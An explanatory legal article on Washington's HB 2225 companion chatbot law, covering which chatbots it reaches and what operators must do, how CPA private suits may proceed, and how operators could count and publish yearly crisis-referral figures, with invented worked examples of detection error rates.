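# Private Lawsuits and Annual Public Disclosures under Washington's Companion Chatbot Law (HB 2225)

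## What the law requires and which chatbots it covers

Washington State's House Bill 2225 (HB 2225) regulates AI companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user across many conversations. It requires companies that offer them to tell users they are talking to a machine, protect minors from sexual content and emotional manipulation, and respond when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. In the law's opening findings, legislators wrote that these systems can imitate empathy and affection, and that young users may become emotionally dependent on them or have thoughts of self-harm reinforced. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no court has applied it yet.

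Lawmakers relied on the state's existing Consumer Protection Act (CPA) to enforce these duties instead of creating a new agency. The CPA, chapter 19.86 of the Revised Code of Washington (RCW), is the state's general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Any violation of HB 2225 counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the CPA, and the state's Attorney General can sue the company over it.

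Individuals can also sue, because the CPA gives them a private right of action, which lets them bring a case over a violation without waiting for a government agency. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's overview, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), they can seek an injunction (a court order to stop or change a practice), actual damages (compensation for proven losses), and reasonable attorney's fees and costs.

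Representative Callan sponsored the bill at Governor Bob Ferguson's request. The House passed it 69–28 on February 17, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*, 2026). The Senate passed an amended version 43–5 on March 6, and the House accepted the changes 74–21 on March 11. Ferguson signed it on March 24 (BillTrack50, *WA HB2225*, 2026). The law is chapter 168 of the Laws of 2026 (Washington State Legislature, *Bills Passed During the 2026 Regular Legislative Session*, 2026) and is codified at RCW 19.440.010 to 19.440.060 (Washington State Legislature, *Codification Tables*, 2026).

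The bill changed considerably before it passed, and some published summaries describe provisions that never became law. Thomas's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* quotes a definition based on a "sustained human-like relationship with a user", which the House had already replaced by its February vote. MyBellinghamNow's *Gov. Ferguson signs over 40 bills in Olympia this week* includes a duty to tell users that the chatbot is not a health professional, which comes from a committee draft. The wording that became law is in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version both chambers passed.

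### What an operator must do

An operator is, roughly, whoever offers the chatbot to people in Washington. Its duties are these:

- Tell every user, clearly and conspicuously, that the chatbot is artificial and not human, when an interaction starts and at least every three hours while it goes on (RCW 19.440.030).
- Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting that notice, including when a user asks it outright (RCW 19.440.030).
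- For known minors, and on chatbots directed to minors, repeat the notice at least every hour, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, suggestive dialogue and manipulative engagement techniques (RCW 19.440.040).
- Maintain and follow a crisis protocol, the procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation or self-harm (RCW 19.440.050).
- Publish the details of that protocol, with a yearly count of crisis referrals (RCW 19.440.050).

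Washington's law will require operators to tell users that a chatbot is not a person, and to repeat the notice three hours later, even when this is obvious. The bill as first filed, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025), required a notice only where a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that California's companion chatbot law still has this condition.

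Most of the other duties are less strict. A committee draft, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), would have required operators to "prohibit and prevent" claims of being human, but the enacted text requires only "reasonable measures" to do so. A single conversation in which a chatbot insists that it is a person would therefore probably not prove a violation by itself. A plaintiff would also have to argue that the operator's precautions were inadequate, which is not necessary when a notice is missing.

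The list of manipulative engagement techniques grew from three in the original bill to eight in the final one. The general idea is a technique that makes the chatbot "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user. The examples are:

- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or company;
- praising the user excessively to build attachment;
- mimicking a romantic partner;
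- acting hurt, lonely or abandoned when the user wants to leave or delete the account;
- steering the user away from family and friends, or toward relying on the chatbot alone;
- encouraging a minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
- discouraging breaks;
- asking for gifts or purchases as the price of keeping the relationship going.

Because the word "including" introduces these examples, a plaintiff could argue that unlisted techniques count as well. The law doesn't protect adults from any of these techniques, so under it a company may still sell adults a chatbot that acts hurt when they log off, provided the company gives the notices and runs a crisis protocol.

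Operators may not offer a companion chatbot in Washington without a crisis protocol that covers users of every age. The protocol must contain reasonable ways to recognize when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or talks about self-harm, which under this law includes eating disorders. It must also include automated or human responses that refer users to help, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line, and reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or explaining how to do it. Mayer Brown notes that Washington, unlike California and Oregon, sets no clinical or evidence-based standard for these measures. Operators therefore have more freedom in designing the protocol but less certainty that a court will find their methods "reasonable".

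### When a chatbot counts as a companion

RCW 19.440.020 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Nearly every modern chatbot converses in natural language and adapts its replies to the user, so coverage will usually depend on whether the chatbot can sustain a relationship.

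The words "is able to" mean that coverage depends on what a chatbot can do. A plaintiff would not have to show that the company designed or advertised its product as a companion, or that anyone grew attached to it. Legislators did not define "relationship", so courts will have to decide how much a chatbot must do to sustain one.

The original bill was much narrower. It covered only systems that simulated a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things: remembering earlier sessions and preferences, asking unprompted personal or emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. The committee draft said explicitly that a system had to do all three. The House replaced the list with the present wording before its February vote. Oregon's law, which passed in the same month as Washington's, uses a very similar list.

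Pinto and Nalaschi (2026), two lawyers at the firm Troutman, write in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action* that the new definition could arguably cover many common chatbots, as long as they recognize users between sessions. Thomas reads the law as applying to AI companions "rather than chatbots more generally", but that reading relies on the discarded definition.

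The definition probably has a broad scope, because legislators thought it necessary to exempt technical-support bots, video game characters and smart speakers. Most of those exemptions would be largely unnecessary if the definition covered only artificial friends and lovers. A better argument for a narrow scope is that a relationship ordinarily means more than a stored preference, and the findings refer to "digital companionship" and emotionally adaptive conversations. A judge could reasonably adopt the narrow reading on that basis.

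### The four exclusions

A product that meets the definition can still escape through one of four exclusions, and each is tighter than its label suggests.

The video game exclusion applies to a bot that is a feature of a game or gaming system and replies only about the game. The bot also must be one that "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. The test is again what the bot is able to do. If a game character runs on a general language model and a player can coax it into talking about a breakup, the studio has arguably lost the exclusion, even if it meant the character to discuss only the game.

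For schools, the exclusion covers "narrowly tailored" tools that serve specific curriculum objectives and do not offer open-ended companionship. The House's February version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) before the Senate's amendments, had a broader exclusion that removed educational uses and educational entities from the definition of "operator". Under the final text, a tutoring bot that only teaches fractions is not covered, but one that also asks about the student's day and remembers the answer may well be.

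The exclusion for voice assistants covers only a stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker and voice command interface, such as a smart speaker. It does not cover an assistant on a website or in a phone app. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists "general virtual assistants" among the excluded products, but the enacted text has no such exclusion, so a company that relied on the summary could wrongly assume its product is exempt.

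The remaining exclusion, which most businesses will want, covers bots used only for operational purposes, productivity and analysis, internal research, technical assistance or customer service. Under an awkwardly worded condition, the bot must also be one that "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions *and* generate outputs" likely to elicit emotional responses in the user. The matching condition for voice devices uses "or" instead of "and".

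"Does not do A or B" plainly means that the device does neither. "Does not do A and B" can mean two things. On a lenient reading, the business bot loses the exclusion only if it does both. On a strict reading it must do neither, just like the smart speaker. The difference matters in two of the four possible cases:

| What the business bot does | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sustains a relationship and stirs emotion | Exclusion lost | Exclusion lost |
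| Sustains a relationship, but its replies are unlikely to stir emotion | Exclusion applies | Exclusion lost |
| Stirs emotion, but does not sustain a relationship | Exclusion applies | Exclusion lost |
| Does neither | Exclusion applies | Exclusion applies |

In practice, the condition will matter most for bots that remember customers but discuss only business. Pinto and Nalaschi read the condition leniently, and the better arguments support their reading. Courts commonly presume that legislators who use different words in neighboring clauses mean different things. The drafting history also supports the lenient reading, since the committee draft denied the exclusion to business systems that had either "sustained relationship-building or emotional simulation", and the House then rewrote the clause with "and".

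The lenient reading also gives the exclusion more effect. Pinto and Nalaschi observe that sustaining a relationship merely restates part of the definition of a companion chatbot. On the strict reading, then, the exclusion could help only a bot that can sustain a relationship but does not, which is an oddly narrow category to legislate for. A plaintiff can respond that the "and" is loose drafting, that the two conditions use otherwise identical words, and that a law about emotional dependency should not treat a shop's bot more leniently than a smart speaker.

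Even a company that wins this point has to show that its bot's replies are unlikely to "elicit emotional responses". The law does not define an emotional response or specify whose response matters or how to measure it. Legislators presumably did not mean to cover a customer's anger when a bot refuses a refund, but they did not exclude it. Defendants may raise this uncertainty in court as a vagueness defense.

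### Operators, users and minors

An operator is any person or entity that "makes available or controls access to" a companion chatbot for users in Washington. The operator does not have to be in Washington, and there is no minimum size, revenue or number of users, so a hobbyist who puts a companion chatbot online has the same duties as the largest AI company. One chatbot can have several operators, since one company may make it available while another controls access to it.

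A user is a natural person who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use" and is not an operator or developer, or an agent of one. Pinto and Nalaschi conclude that the law doesn't cover tools for employees or business-to-business products. That seems right in ordinary cases, but it is less clear when an employee confides in a workplace chatbot about a divorce, which is hard to call anything but personal use.

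The special duties toward minors begin when the operator "knows" that a user is under 18. The committee draft defined "knows" broadly. It covered any age the user gave when opening the account or mentioned in a chat the operator had a right to access, and any age the operator assigned to the user for purposes such as advertising. Under the draft, operators did not have to collect new data to find out a user's age. The House removed the definition before its February vote. Nine days later, Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony from a think tank, criticized vague definitions in the bill. The Senate did not restore the definition of "knows."

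Operators will probably argue that "knows" means actual knowledge. They can point to Oregon, where, according to Mayer Brown's comparison, an operator need only have "reason to believe" that a user is a minor, and to Washington's decision to drop the broader definition. This argument is strong where an operator could only have guessed a user's age from slang or school-night hours. It is much weaker where the user typed a birth date into the sign-up form, or where the company's advertising system had already placed the user in a teenage group. The hard case is a fourteen-year-old who mentions the ninth grade once, in a chat that no employee reads. Because the law does not require operators to check anyone's age, a company that doesn't ask may know less about its users' ages than a more careful company does.

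The duties also apply if a chatbot is "directed to minors", whether or not the operator knows anything about a particular user. This limits what an operator can gain by not asking users their age. The law doesn't define this phrase either, but courts will probably look at the chatbot's characters, subject matter and advertising. A general-purpose chatbot that is popular with teenagers is harder to classify, because "directed to" suggests the audience a company aims at rather than the one it gets. If a chatbot is directed to minors, the duties cover all of its users, so adults who use a children's companion should get the hourly notice too.

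### Four products

An app that sells a romantic companion with a name, a face and a memory of every conversation meets the law's definition on any reading and fits none of the exclusions. The operator can offer romance to adults as long as the required notices appear and the companion does not claim to be human, even in character. When the operator knows a user is a minor, mimicking a romantic partner is one of the law's listed manipulative techniques. Because romantic companionship is the whole product, the only sensible measure is to keep known minors off the app.

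A general assistant with memory is the most contested case and affects the most people. The original definition would have covered it only if it asked unprompted personal questions, but the enacted definition has no such requirement. Although it was not built for companionship, an assistant that recalls a user's job, illness and quarrel with a sister, and returns to them a week later, is plausibly "able to sustain a relationship". No exclusion fits, because people use it for far more than business tasks and it is not a stand-alone speaker.

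Nickelsburg (2026), in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*, reported that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic will have to add new disclosures to their popular chatbots. That report covered both HB 2225 and House Bill 1170, a law on tracing AI-generated content, so it does not settle whether HB 2225 applies to those chatbots. Still, a company that offers such an assistant should expect plaintiffs to treat it as a companion chatbot, and would be wise to comply. Turning off memory would strengthen the argument that the law does not apply, but users who can reopen and continue old conversations would still have some continuity.

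Whether the law covers a shop's customer-service bot depends on what the bot does. If it answers questions about delivery times and starts afresh with each visitor, it probably cannot sustain a relationship and so does not meet the definition. If it greets returning customers by name and remembers their orders, it may meet the definition, and the shop would then need the exclusion, which would apply only on the lenient reading of "and". MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* identifies bots of this kind, which retain user information and personalize their replies, as the uncertain cases. If the shop also gives the bot a chatty persona that asks after the customer's family, it risks losing the exclusion on both readings. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* advises businesses to watch what goes into "teaching" a customer-service bot, so that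 it does not "morph into a companion bot", and to filter out conversations about suicide or sex.

The last case is an app that a small company builds on another company's model. If the app is a companion chatbot, the small company is its operator because it makes the chatbot available to users. It cannot hand its duties to the supplier, so it needs its own notices and crisis protocol even if the supplier's model already does some of the crisis detection.

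It is less clear whether the supplier is also an operator. The original bill exempted underlying general-purpose models unless someone offered, configured or deployed them as a companion, or they behaved like one. The committee draft kept that exemption, but the version the House passed in February and the enacted law omit it. At the same time, the House stopped defining anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot as an operator, and "develops" was the word most likely to cover model suppliers.

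A supplier can now argue that it provides a model to another business and makes no companion chatbot available to anyone in Washington. A plaintiff would answer that a supplier "controls access" to the chatbot if it runs the model on its own servers and can cut the app off at any time. That argument has some force, but very little against a supplier that published its model for anyone to download, because that supplier can no longer control access.

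## Preparing and publishing the annual disclosure

For the annual disclosure, section 5(3) of the bill requires an operator to publish its crisis protocol and count the "crisis referral notifications" it issued in the previous calendar year. The law does not define that phrase, but it appears to mean messages that refer users to a hotline or other crisis resource.

Published guides describe that sentence in conflicting ways. Morgan Lewis writes that operators in Washington and Oregon must "publish annual reports" on their protocols and referrals. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, concludes that Washington has no reporting requirement comparable to California's and Oregon's.

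Either description could mislead an operator. Section 5(3) does not use the words "annual report", name an agency to receive one, or set a deadline or format. But the operator must still disclose a new figure every year, because "the preceding calendar year" changes each January. Gluck's chart quotes the counting requirement, but a company that read only the comparison column could conclude that it doesn't have to count anything.

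### How the report to the Attorney General disappeared

The bill briefly included a requirement to report to the Attorney General, so some operators may also have heard that they must do so. As filed on December 31, 2025, the bill required operators to publish both the protocol and the count on their websites, and did not mention apps. Under the Washington State Legislature's committee draft of January 2026, operators would have published the protocol on their websites and in their apps, but sent the count each year to the Attorney General's office. The draft did not require anyone to make the count public.

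The House reversed this on February 17. It dropped the report to the Attorney General and put the count back into the public disclosure, on the website and in the app, and that arrangement became law.

As a result, an operator cannot meet the duty by filing a form. No official receives the number, checks it or sends a reminder when it is late, although the Attorney General can still sue over a missing or false one. The legislative history also helps an operator whose critics complain that a web page is not a proper report, because legislators removed the words "annually report" from the bill.

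The House's version required operators to describe how they respond to expressions of "suicidal ideation or harm", which could have included threats against other people. The Senate changed "harm" to "self-harm", and the enacted text keeps that wording. An operator that refers a violent user to an anger-management service can therefore probably leave that referral out of the count.

### Writing down the protocol

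An operator should begin by writing down what its product does. The law requires the operator to implement the protocol as well as maintain it, so a published description that does not match the product is evidence of a problem. For example, if the safety team's document still lists human reviewers who have left the company, publishing it puts a false statement on the website. The engineers who run the detection system should check the draft against the live product before the lawyers edit it.

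Companies that already serve California should have a page to start from, because the California Legislature's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has required operators to publish details of their crisis protocols online since January 1, 2026. They should adapt that page for Washington, whose protocol must cover eating disorders, which California's law does not mention. The page should also explain how the operator keeps its chatbot from giving instructions for self-harm.

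The law calls for "details" without saying how many. A promise to take user safety seriously contains none and would almost certainly fail. At the other extreme, a full list of trigger phrases would show users how to avoid detection, and the law has no exception for trade secrets or security. An operator can reasonably argue that it need not publish instructions for defeating its own safeguards, but it would have trouble using that argument to justify a page with no specifics at all. A useful description would probably cover:

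- whether the system examines single messages or the whole conversation, and whether it covers voice and images;
- what the user sees after a detection, including which hotline;
- whether a person ever reviews the conversation;
- what happens if the user keeps talking about suicide after the referral;
- which of the company's products and languages the protocol covers.

The law does not require the operator to publish accuracy figures. But if a detector works well in English and barely works in Spanish, an unqualified claim that it detects suicidal statements would mislead a Spanish-speaking parent who relied on it.

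### Defining a referral

If a user mentions suicide three times in one evening and sees a hotline message each time, the operator could record this as three referrals, one conversation or one user.

The wording favors reporting three notifications, because Section 5(3) calls for the number of "notifications issued to users" and the operator issued three. California and Oregon use similar wording that supports this reading, requiring operators to count the "number of times" they made a referral. Counting conversations is easier to defend if the product shows one banner that stays on the screen for the whole chat. Counting people is the weakest choice, because the legislature could have asked for the number of users.

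Even an operator that counts messages has to decide when a message is new. If the user reloads the page and the same banner appears again, most people would say that nothing new has happened. A workable rule is to count a notification when the user first sees it, and to count another only when the user writes something new that triggers one.

It is harder to decide whether to count referrals that the AI model writes itself. Many products can show an automatic banner with a hotline number, but the model may also suggest calling the hotline in an ordinary reply. An operator could argue that only the banner is a "notification", because elsewhere the law uses that word for the notice that the chatbot is not human, which suggests a separate, recognizable message. The referral requirement uses a broader word, "responses", and legislators may have chosen the two words deliberately.

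The law lets operators refer users through "automated or human-mediated responses", so a company could meet its duty entirely through replies that the model writes. If only banners counted, that company could make thousands of referrals and report zero. A court would probably resist that reading because it defeats one of the law's stated purposes, to "support transparency in suicide prevention efforts". It is safer to count every referral, including those from human staff, and report the number of banners separately.

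Model-written referrals are harder to count because no banner system records them. The operator has to search the chatbot's replies for hotline names and numbers, or run a second model to label the replies. Either method will misclassify some replies. For example, if a student writing an essay about the national suicide hotline asks what 988 is for, the reply will look like a referral. An operator that uses either method should call the resulting count an estimate.

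Several other cases come up often enough to settle in advance:

- A permanent hotline link at the bottom of every screen is not a response to anything a user wrote, so it should not count.
- A false alarm should count. If a song lyric sets off the detector and the user sees a hotline message, the operator has issued a notification, whatever the user meant.
- A detection that produced no message should not count, because the operator issued nothing.
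- Staff tests should not count, since the operator's own staff are not "users" under the law.
- A referral to an eating disorder helpline probably should count, because the law treats eating disorders as part of self-harm.

### Washington users or all users

The natural reading of section 5(3) is that the operator must count referrals to all its users, wherever they live. The section refers to notifications issued to "users", and the enacted definition of a user has no geographic limit. But the definition of an operator refers to "users in this state", so legislators evidently knew how to limit a provision to Washington.

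An operator can reply that a state law ordinarily governs dealings with people in that state, and that Washington has no obvious reason to require a count of referrals in Brazil. A court worried about the state's power over conduct elsewhere might accept this respectable argument, but an operator that publishes only a Washington figure risks a court rejecting it.

The Washington figure is also harder to produce. Operators often know a user's location only from an internet address, which can point to the wrong place when someone travels or uses a virtual private network. Publishing the figure can also threaten privacy when an operator is very small. If a hobbyist's chatbot has four users in Washington who know one another, a published count of one could lead them to guess who it was. Washington's law, unlike California's and Oregon's, doesn't forbid personal information in the reports, but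 operators should leave it out anyway.

An operator can avoid guessing which reading is correct by publishing both figures. The worldwide number satisfies the natural reading, and an estimate for Washington satisfies the narrow one. The law does not prevent an operator from disclosing more than it must. If the Washington number is very small, the operator could give a range such as "fewer than ten".

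### An invented example

Suppose a company's chatbot showed 6,000 referral messages during 2027. They appeared in 4,000 conversations with 2,500 users worldwide, of whom 60 were in Washington. All these figures are invented. If the Washington users were typical, each received 2.4 messages in 1.6 conversations on average, and the possible totals are:

| What the company counts | All users | Washington users |
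|---|---:|---:|
| Referral messages | 6,000 | about 144 |
| Conversations with a referral | 4,000 | about 96 |
| People who received a referral | 2,500 | 60 |

A company could therefore publish 6,000 or 60 for the same events. If 1,500 of the 6,000 messages were referrals written by the model rather than banners, a company that counted only banners would publish 4,500.

The figure closest to the law's wording is 6,000. Whichever number the company puts first, it should state its counting rule right beside it. A reader who sees only "60" would naturally assume that the company made 60 referrals in total, when it made a hundred times as many. A bare "6,000" could mislead too, by suggesting 6,000 people in crisis. The company could write:

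> In 2027 our chatbot showed 6,000 crisis referral messages to users worldwide. We count every message that directs a user to a hotline or other crisis service after the user appears to mention suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The count includes automatic banners and referrals in the chatbot's own replies. The messages appeared in 4,000 conversations with 2,500 people. We estimate that 60 of those people were in Washington.

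This takes five sentences and gives critics little basis for claiming that the company concealed something. It also gives readers some of the context they need to use the numbers to judge safety. The company should keep the same rule from year to year. If it changes the rule, it should publish the old and new counts side by side at least once so that readers don't mistake a change in method for a change in the number of referrals.

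### Logging and adding up

An operator can produce these totals only if it logs each referral when it happens. Each entry needs to include the date and time, the product, the type of referral, and pseudonymous codes for the conversation and the user. Recording an approximate location also lets the operator make the Washington estimate. The operator does not need to log the conversation itself, and leaving it out limits the damage if the log leaks.

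The system should log each message when it appears on the user's screen. If it logs the message when the detector fires, the total will include messages that never loaded.

A company that builds an app on another company's model should settle in the contract who keeps the log of referrals. The app company must publish its own disclosure, but the supplier's safety system may insert the hotline message. Without the supplier's records, the app company would have to reconstruct the number of referrals from saved chats, if it saved any. If the supplier is also an operator, both companies may report the same referrals, so each should note the overlap.

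At the end of the year, the company has to remove test accounts and duplicates and count the remaining referrals. Time zones can change the total slightly. A referral made in Seattle at 11 p.m. on December 31 is dated January 1 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many servers use, so the company should use one time zone consistently. The law also does not specify whether a company with several chatbots may publish one combined total. Publishing separate totals is more cautious, because each app must contain a disclosure and its users will expect the number to describe the chatbot they are using.

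A second employee should repeat the calculation from the log before the company publishes the result. If an error turns up later, the company should correct the page, date the correction and keep the old version.

### The first January

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when the preceding calendar year will be 2026. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* calls it unclear whether operators should count referrals made before the effective date.

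On a literal reading they should, because Section 5(3) contains no exception for the first year. Requiring a company to publish a fact about 2026 in 2027 is also not obviously retroactive, because the law would not be punishing anything the company did in 2026.

Operators can fairly respond that the sentence presents the count as one of the details of "the protocols required by this section", and that the section did not yet require a protocol in 2026. Courts also usually presume that a new law applies only to the future. A judge would probably be reluctant to penalize a company for lacking records that no law had required it to keep.

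That last point is much weaker for companies that also operate in California. SB 243 was in force throughout 2026 and required them to refer users to crisis services. Their first annual report to California, due from July 1, 2027, covers the preceding calendar year, which is also 2026. A company that has to give California a 2026 figure that summer would struggle to explain why its Washington disclosure the previous winter had none.

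An operator that counted its referrals in 2026 should publish the figure in January 2027. If its records start partway through the year, it can give the figure with the dates it covers. If it has no records, it should state on the page that it did not count referrals in 2026 and will publish a 2027 figure in January 2028. It should not print a zero, which readers would take to mean that nobody received a referral. An operator that keeps no log today should start one before the law takes effect, since every later disclosure depends on it.

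The lack of a deadline creates a smaller version of this problem every year. On January 1, 2028, a page that still shows the 2026 count will be out of date because the preceding year is now 2027, and the law allows no time to compile the new count. A court would probably tolerate a short delay, but nobody can yet say how short. A running total that updates automatically would let the operator publish within days, and showing the date of the last update would help demonstrate that the operator acted promptly.

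### Publishing in both places

The operator must publish the disclosure on its "website or websites" and in any mobile or web-based app through which people use the chatbot. A company with a different site for each brand should put the disclosure on every site that offers a companion chatbot. Because the disclosure has to be public, the website version should not require a login.

It is unclear whether a link inside the app is enough. An operator could argue that a menu item that opens the web page puts the disclosure within the app. A plaintiff could respond that the law lists the website and the app separately, and that a link leaves the information only on the website. Copying the text into the app takes almost no work and avoids this dispute.

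The law requires the notice that the chatbot is not human to be "clear and conspicuous", but it does not set that standard for this disclosure. The operator does not have to interrupt a conversation to show it. A page under "Safety" in the settings menu would probably be enough, but a page that users can reach only by searching the terms of service would invite a complaint that the operator hid the disclosure.

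Some products don't fit the wording well. The operator of a companion that runs inside another company's messaging app does not control that app. The operator could put the disclosure in the bot's profile or have the bot supply it on request, and should do both if the messaging company allows it. A program installed on a desktop computer is arguably neither "mobile" nor "web-based", but an operator gains little by leaving the disclosure out.

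After publishing the page, the operator should keep the log, the written counting rule, the calculation, and dated copies of the page and the protocol. These records are its best defense if someone sues over a missing or false disclosure. HB 2225 sets no retention period. One benchmark is a new California child safety law that requires audited companies to keep their documentation for as long as the chatbot is in use plus five years.

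### What California and Oregon require

Most operators that serve Washington also serve its neighbors, and will want one count that works in every state. Oregon's duties come from the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect on the same day as Washington's law. The three sets of duties overlap without matching:

| | Washington | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
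| Protocol | Operator's website and app | Operator's website | Operator's website |
| Yearly count | Operator's website and app | Report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online | Report on a public website |
| Timing | No stated deadline | Every year from July 1, 2027 | By December 31 each year |
| Personal information | No rule in this law | Forbidden in the report | Forbidden in the report |

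Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* explains that Oregon and Washington changed California's model by having operators report online instead of to a state agency. Oregon's bill changed in much the same way as Washington's. It first had operators send their reports to the Oregon Health Authority, and later had them post the reports on a public website instead. Gluck's distinction between Oregon's "report" and Washington's "disclosure" makes little practical difference, because in both states the operator posts its protocol and a yearly number online. Washington is stricter about where the operator must post them.

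The deadlines differ more, since an Oregon report on 2027 is not due until December 31, 2028, almost a year after the same figure should appear in Washington. An operator that updates its page each January would meet both states' requirements, provided the page also covers what Oregon requires in the protocol. That includes evidence-based detection methods and clinical best practices for deciding how the chatbot responds when a user remains suicidal after a referral.

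Oregon's first report also raises the question of how to count 2026 referrals, and operators there have a better argument for reporting none. Oregon requires them to count referrals "under subsection (3)" of a law that was not in force in 2026, so arguably there were no such referrals that year. Washington's wording ties the count to the law less directly.

California's report may include "only the information listed" in the law: the number of referral notifications, the protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation, and the protocols for stopping the chatbot from discussing it. Read strictly, this could exclude an explanation of how the notifications were counted. Treating a short definition as part of the number is more sensible, but an operator that is unsure can put the full explanation on its own website, where no such limit applies.

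The totals may also differ between states for legitimate reasons. A referral to an eating disorder helpline probably belongs in Washington's count, while California's law covers suicide and self-harm without mentioning eating disorders. An operator that publishes 6,000 referrals in one state and reports 5,400 in another should explain the difference before a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer notices it.

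California's SB 1119, the child safety law that Governor Newsom signed on September 10, adds to these duties but leaves SB 243's reporting section, including the yearly count, unchanged (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 1, 2027, operators that allow child users must also publish a child safety policy that broadly describes their crisis response protocols. Larger operators must later publish summaries of independent audits, the first of which are due by January 1, 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032.

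GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) describes another California bill, which would require operators to report every "credible crisis expression" they detect, beginning in 2028. The bill passed the Assembly, but its author canceled a final committee hearing in the Senate in June 2026, and it had not become law by early July. Its count would include a user who threatened suicide even if the chatbot failed to offer a hotline. Washington's count includes that user only if a referral followed, so an operator that detects a crisis but makes no referral reports a lower number.

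## What the published crisis-referral numbers can show

A chatbot's count of crisis referrals depends on how many people use it, how many of them talk about suicide or self-harm, how well the operator's system recognizes those conversations, and how many referrals each person sees. False alarms add to the total. As a formula:

> Referrals = (crisis conversations × share detected + other conversations × share wrongly flagged) × referrals per flagged conversation

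Operators will have to publish only the result. A high number may mean many users in distress, a sensitive detector or a lot of false alarms. A low one may mean few such users, or a detector that misses them. The Washington State Legislature did not require operators to publish the figures that would tell these explanations apart:

- how many people used the chatbot, or how many conversations they had;
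- how many crises the system missed;
- how many referrals were false alarms;
- what happened after a referral, such as whether the user contacted the hotline;
- how old the users were.

The lack of an age breakdown is odd in a law whose findings emphasize the risks to minors. A parent who reads that an app made 6,000 referrals cannot tell whether any went to a teenager.

### An example with invented rates

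Suppose people have 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot in a year, and 1,500 of those conversations (0.15%) contain suicidal ideation. The operator's detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and each flagged conversation gets one referral. All these rates are invented.

The detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 real cases and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 conversations. The operator therefore publishes a count of 11,335 referrals, of which about 12% are correct.

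A 1% error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones because it applies to a group more than 600 times as large as the group in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time:

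| Invented case | Published referrals | Correct referrals | Crises missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 11,335 | 1,350 (12%) | 150 |
| Stricter threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 2,897 | 900 (31%) | 600 |
| Better detector: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 3,422 | 1,425 (42%) | 75 |
| Original detector, twice as many crisis conversations | 12,670 | 2,700 (21%) | 300 |

With a stricter threshold, the operator cuts its published number by about three quarters and misses four times as many people. The better detector produces a similar number while missing far fewer people. Someone who saw only the published numbers, 2,897 and 3,422, could not tell which company had the safer product.

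In the last row, the number of suicidal conversations doubles but the published count rises by only 12%, because most of the referrals were already false alarms. A steady count from year to year is therefore weak evidence that users' distress has stayed the same.

Thresholds can change real counts by a similar amount. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for its maker, Slingshot AI. An AI model checked 10,000 conversations from September 2025 four times each for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 576 at least once, but only 258 at least three times.

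The stricter rule seems to have done little harm in this case. Among the 318 conversations it would have dropped, reviewers found no confirmed crisis in which Ash had failed to offer help. A lower number is not always worse, but Slingshot AI could only establish this by examining the conversations.

### How often users talk about suicide

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 post. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved. The invented example applies the same 0.15% to conversations rather than weekly users.

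The rate depends heavily on who uses the product. When clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 Ash conversations, they found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports standard questionnaire results from adults who had signed up to try Sona, another mental health chatbot. In a first group of 624, 13% reported recent thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. In a second group of 650, all recruited for having at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 20.5% did. Questionnaire answers don't show how many people would say the same to a chatbot, but these suggest that an app for lonely or depressed people would make many more referrals per user than a homework helper, even if both handled crises equally well.

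A journalist who knows roughly how many people use a chatbot can roughly check whether its referral count is plausible. At OpenAI's rate, an app with a million weekly users would have about 1,500 people showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If that app reported only 40 referrals for a whole year, either its users would have to be very different from ChatGPT's or its system would have to be missing most of the people showing these signs. The journalist couldn't tell which from this check alone, but would have good reason to ask the company.

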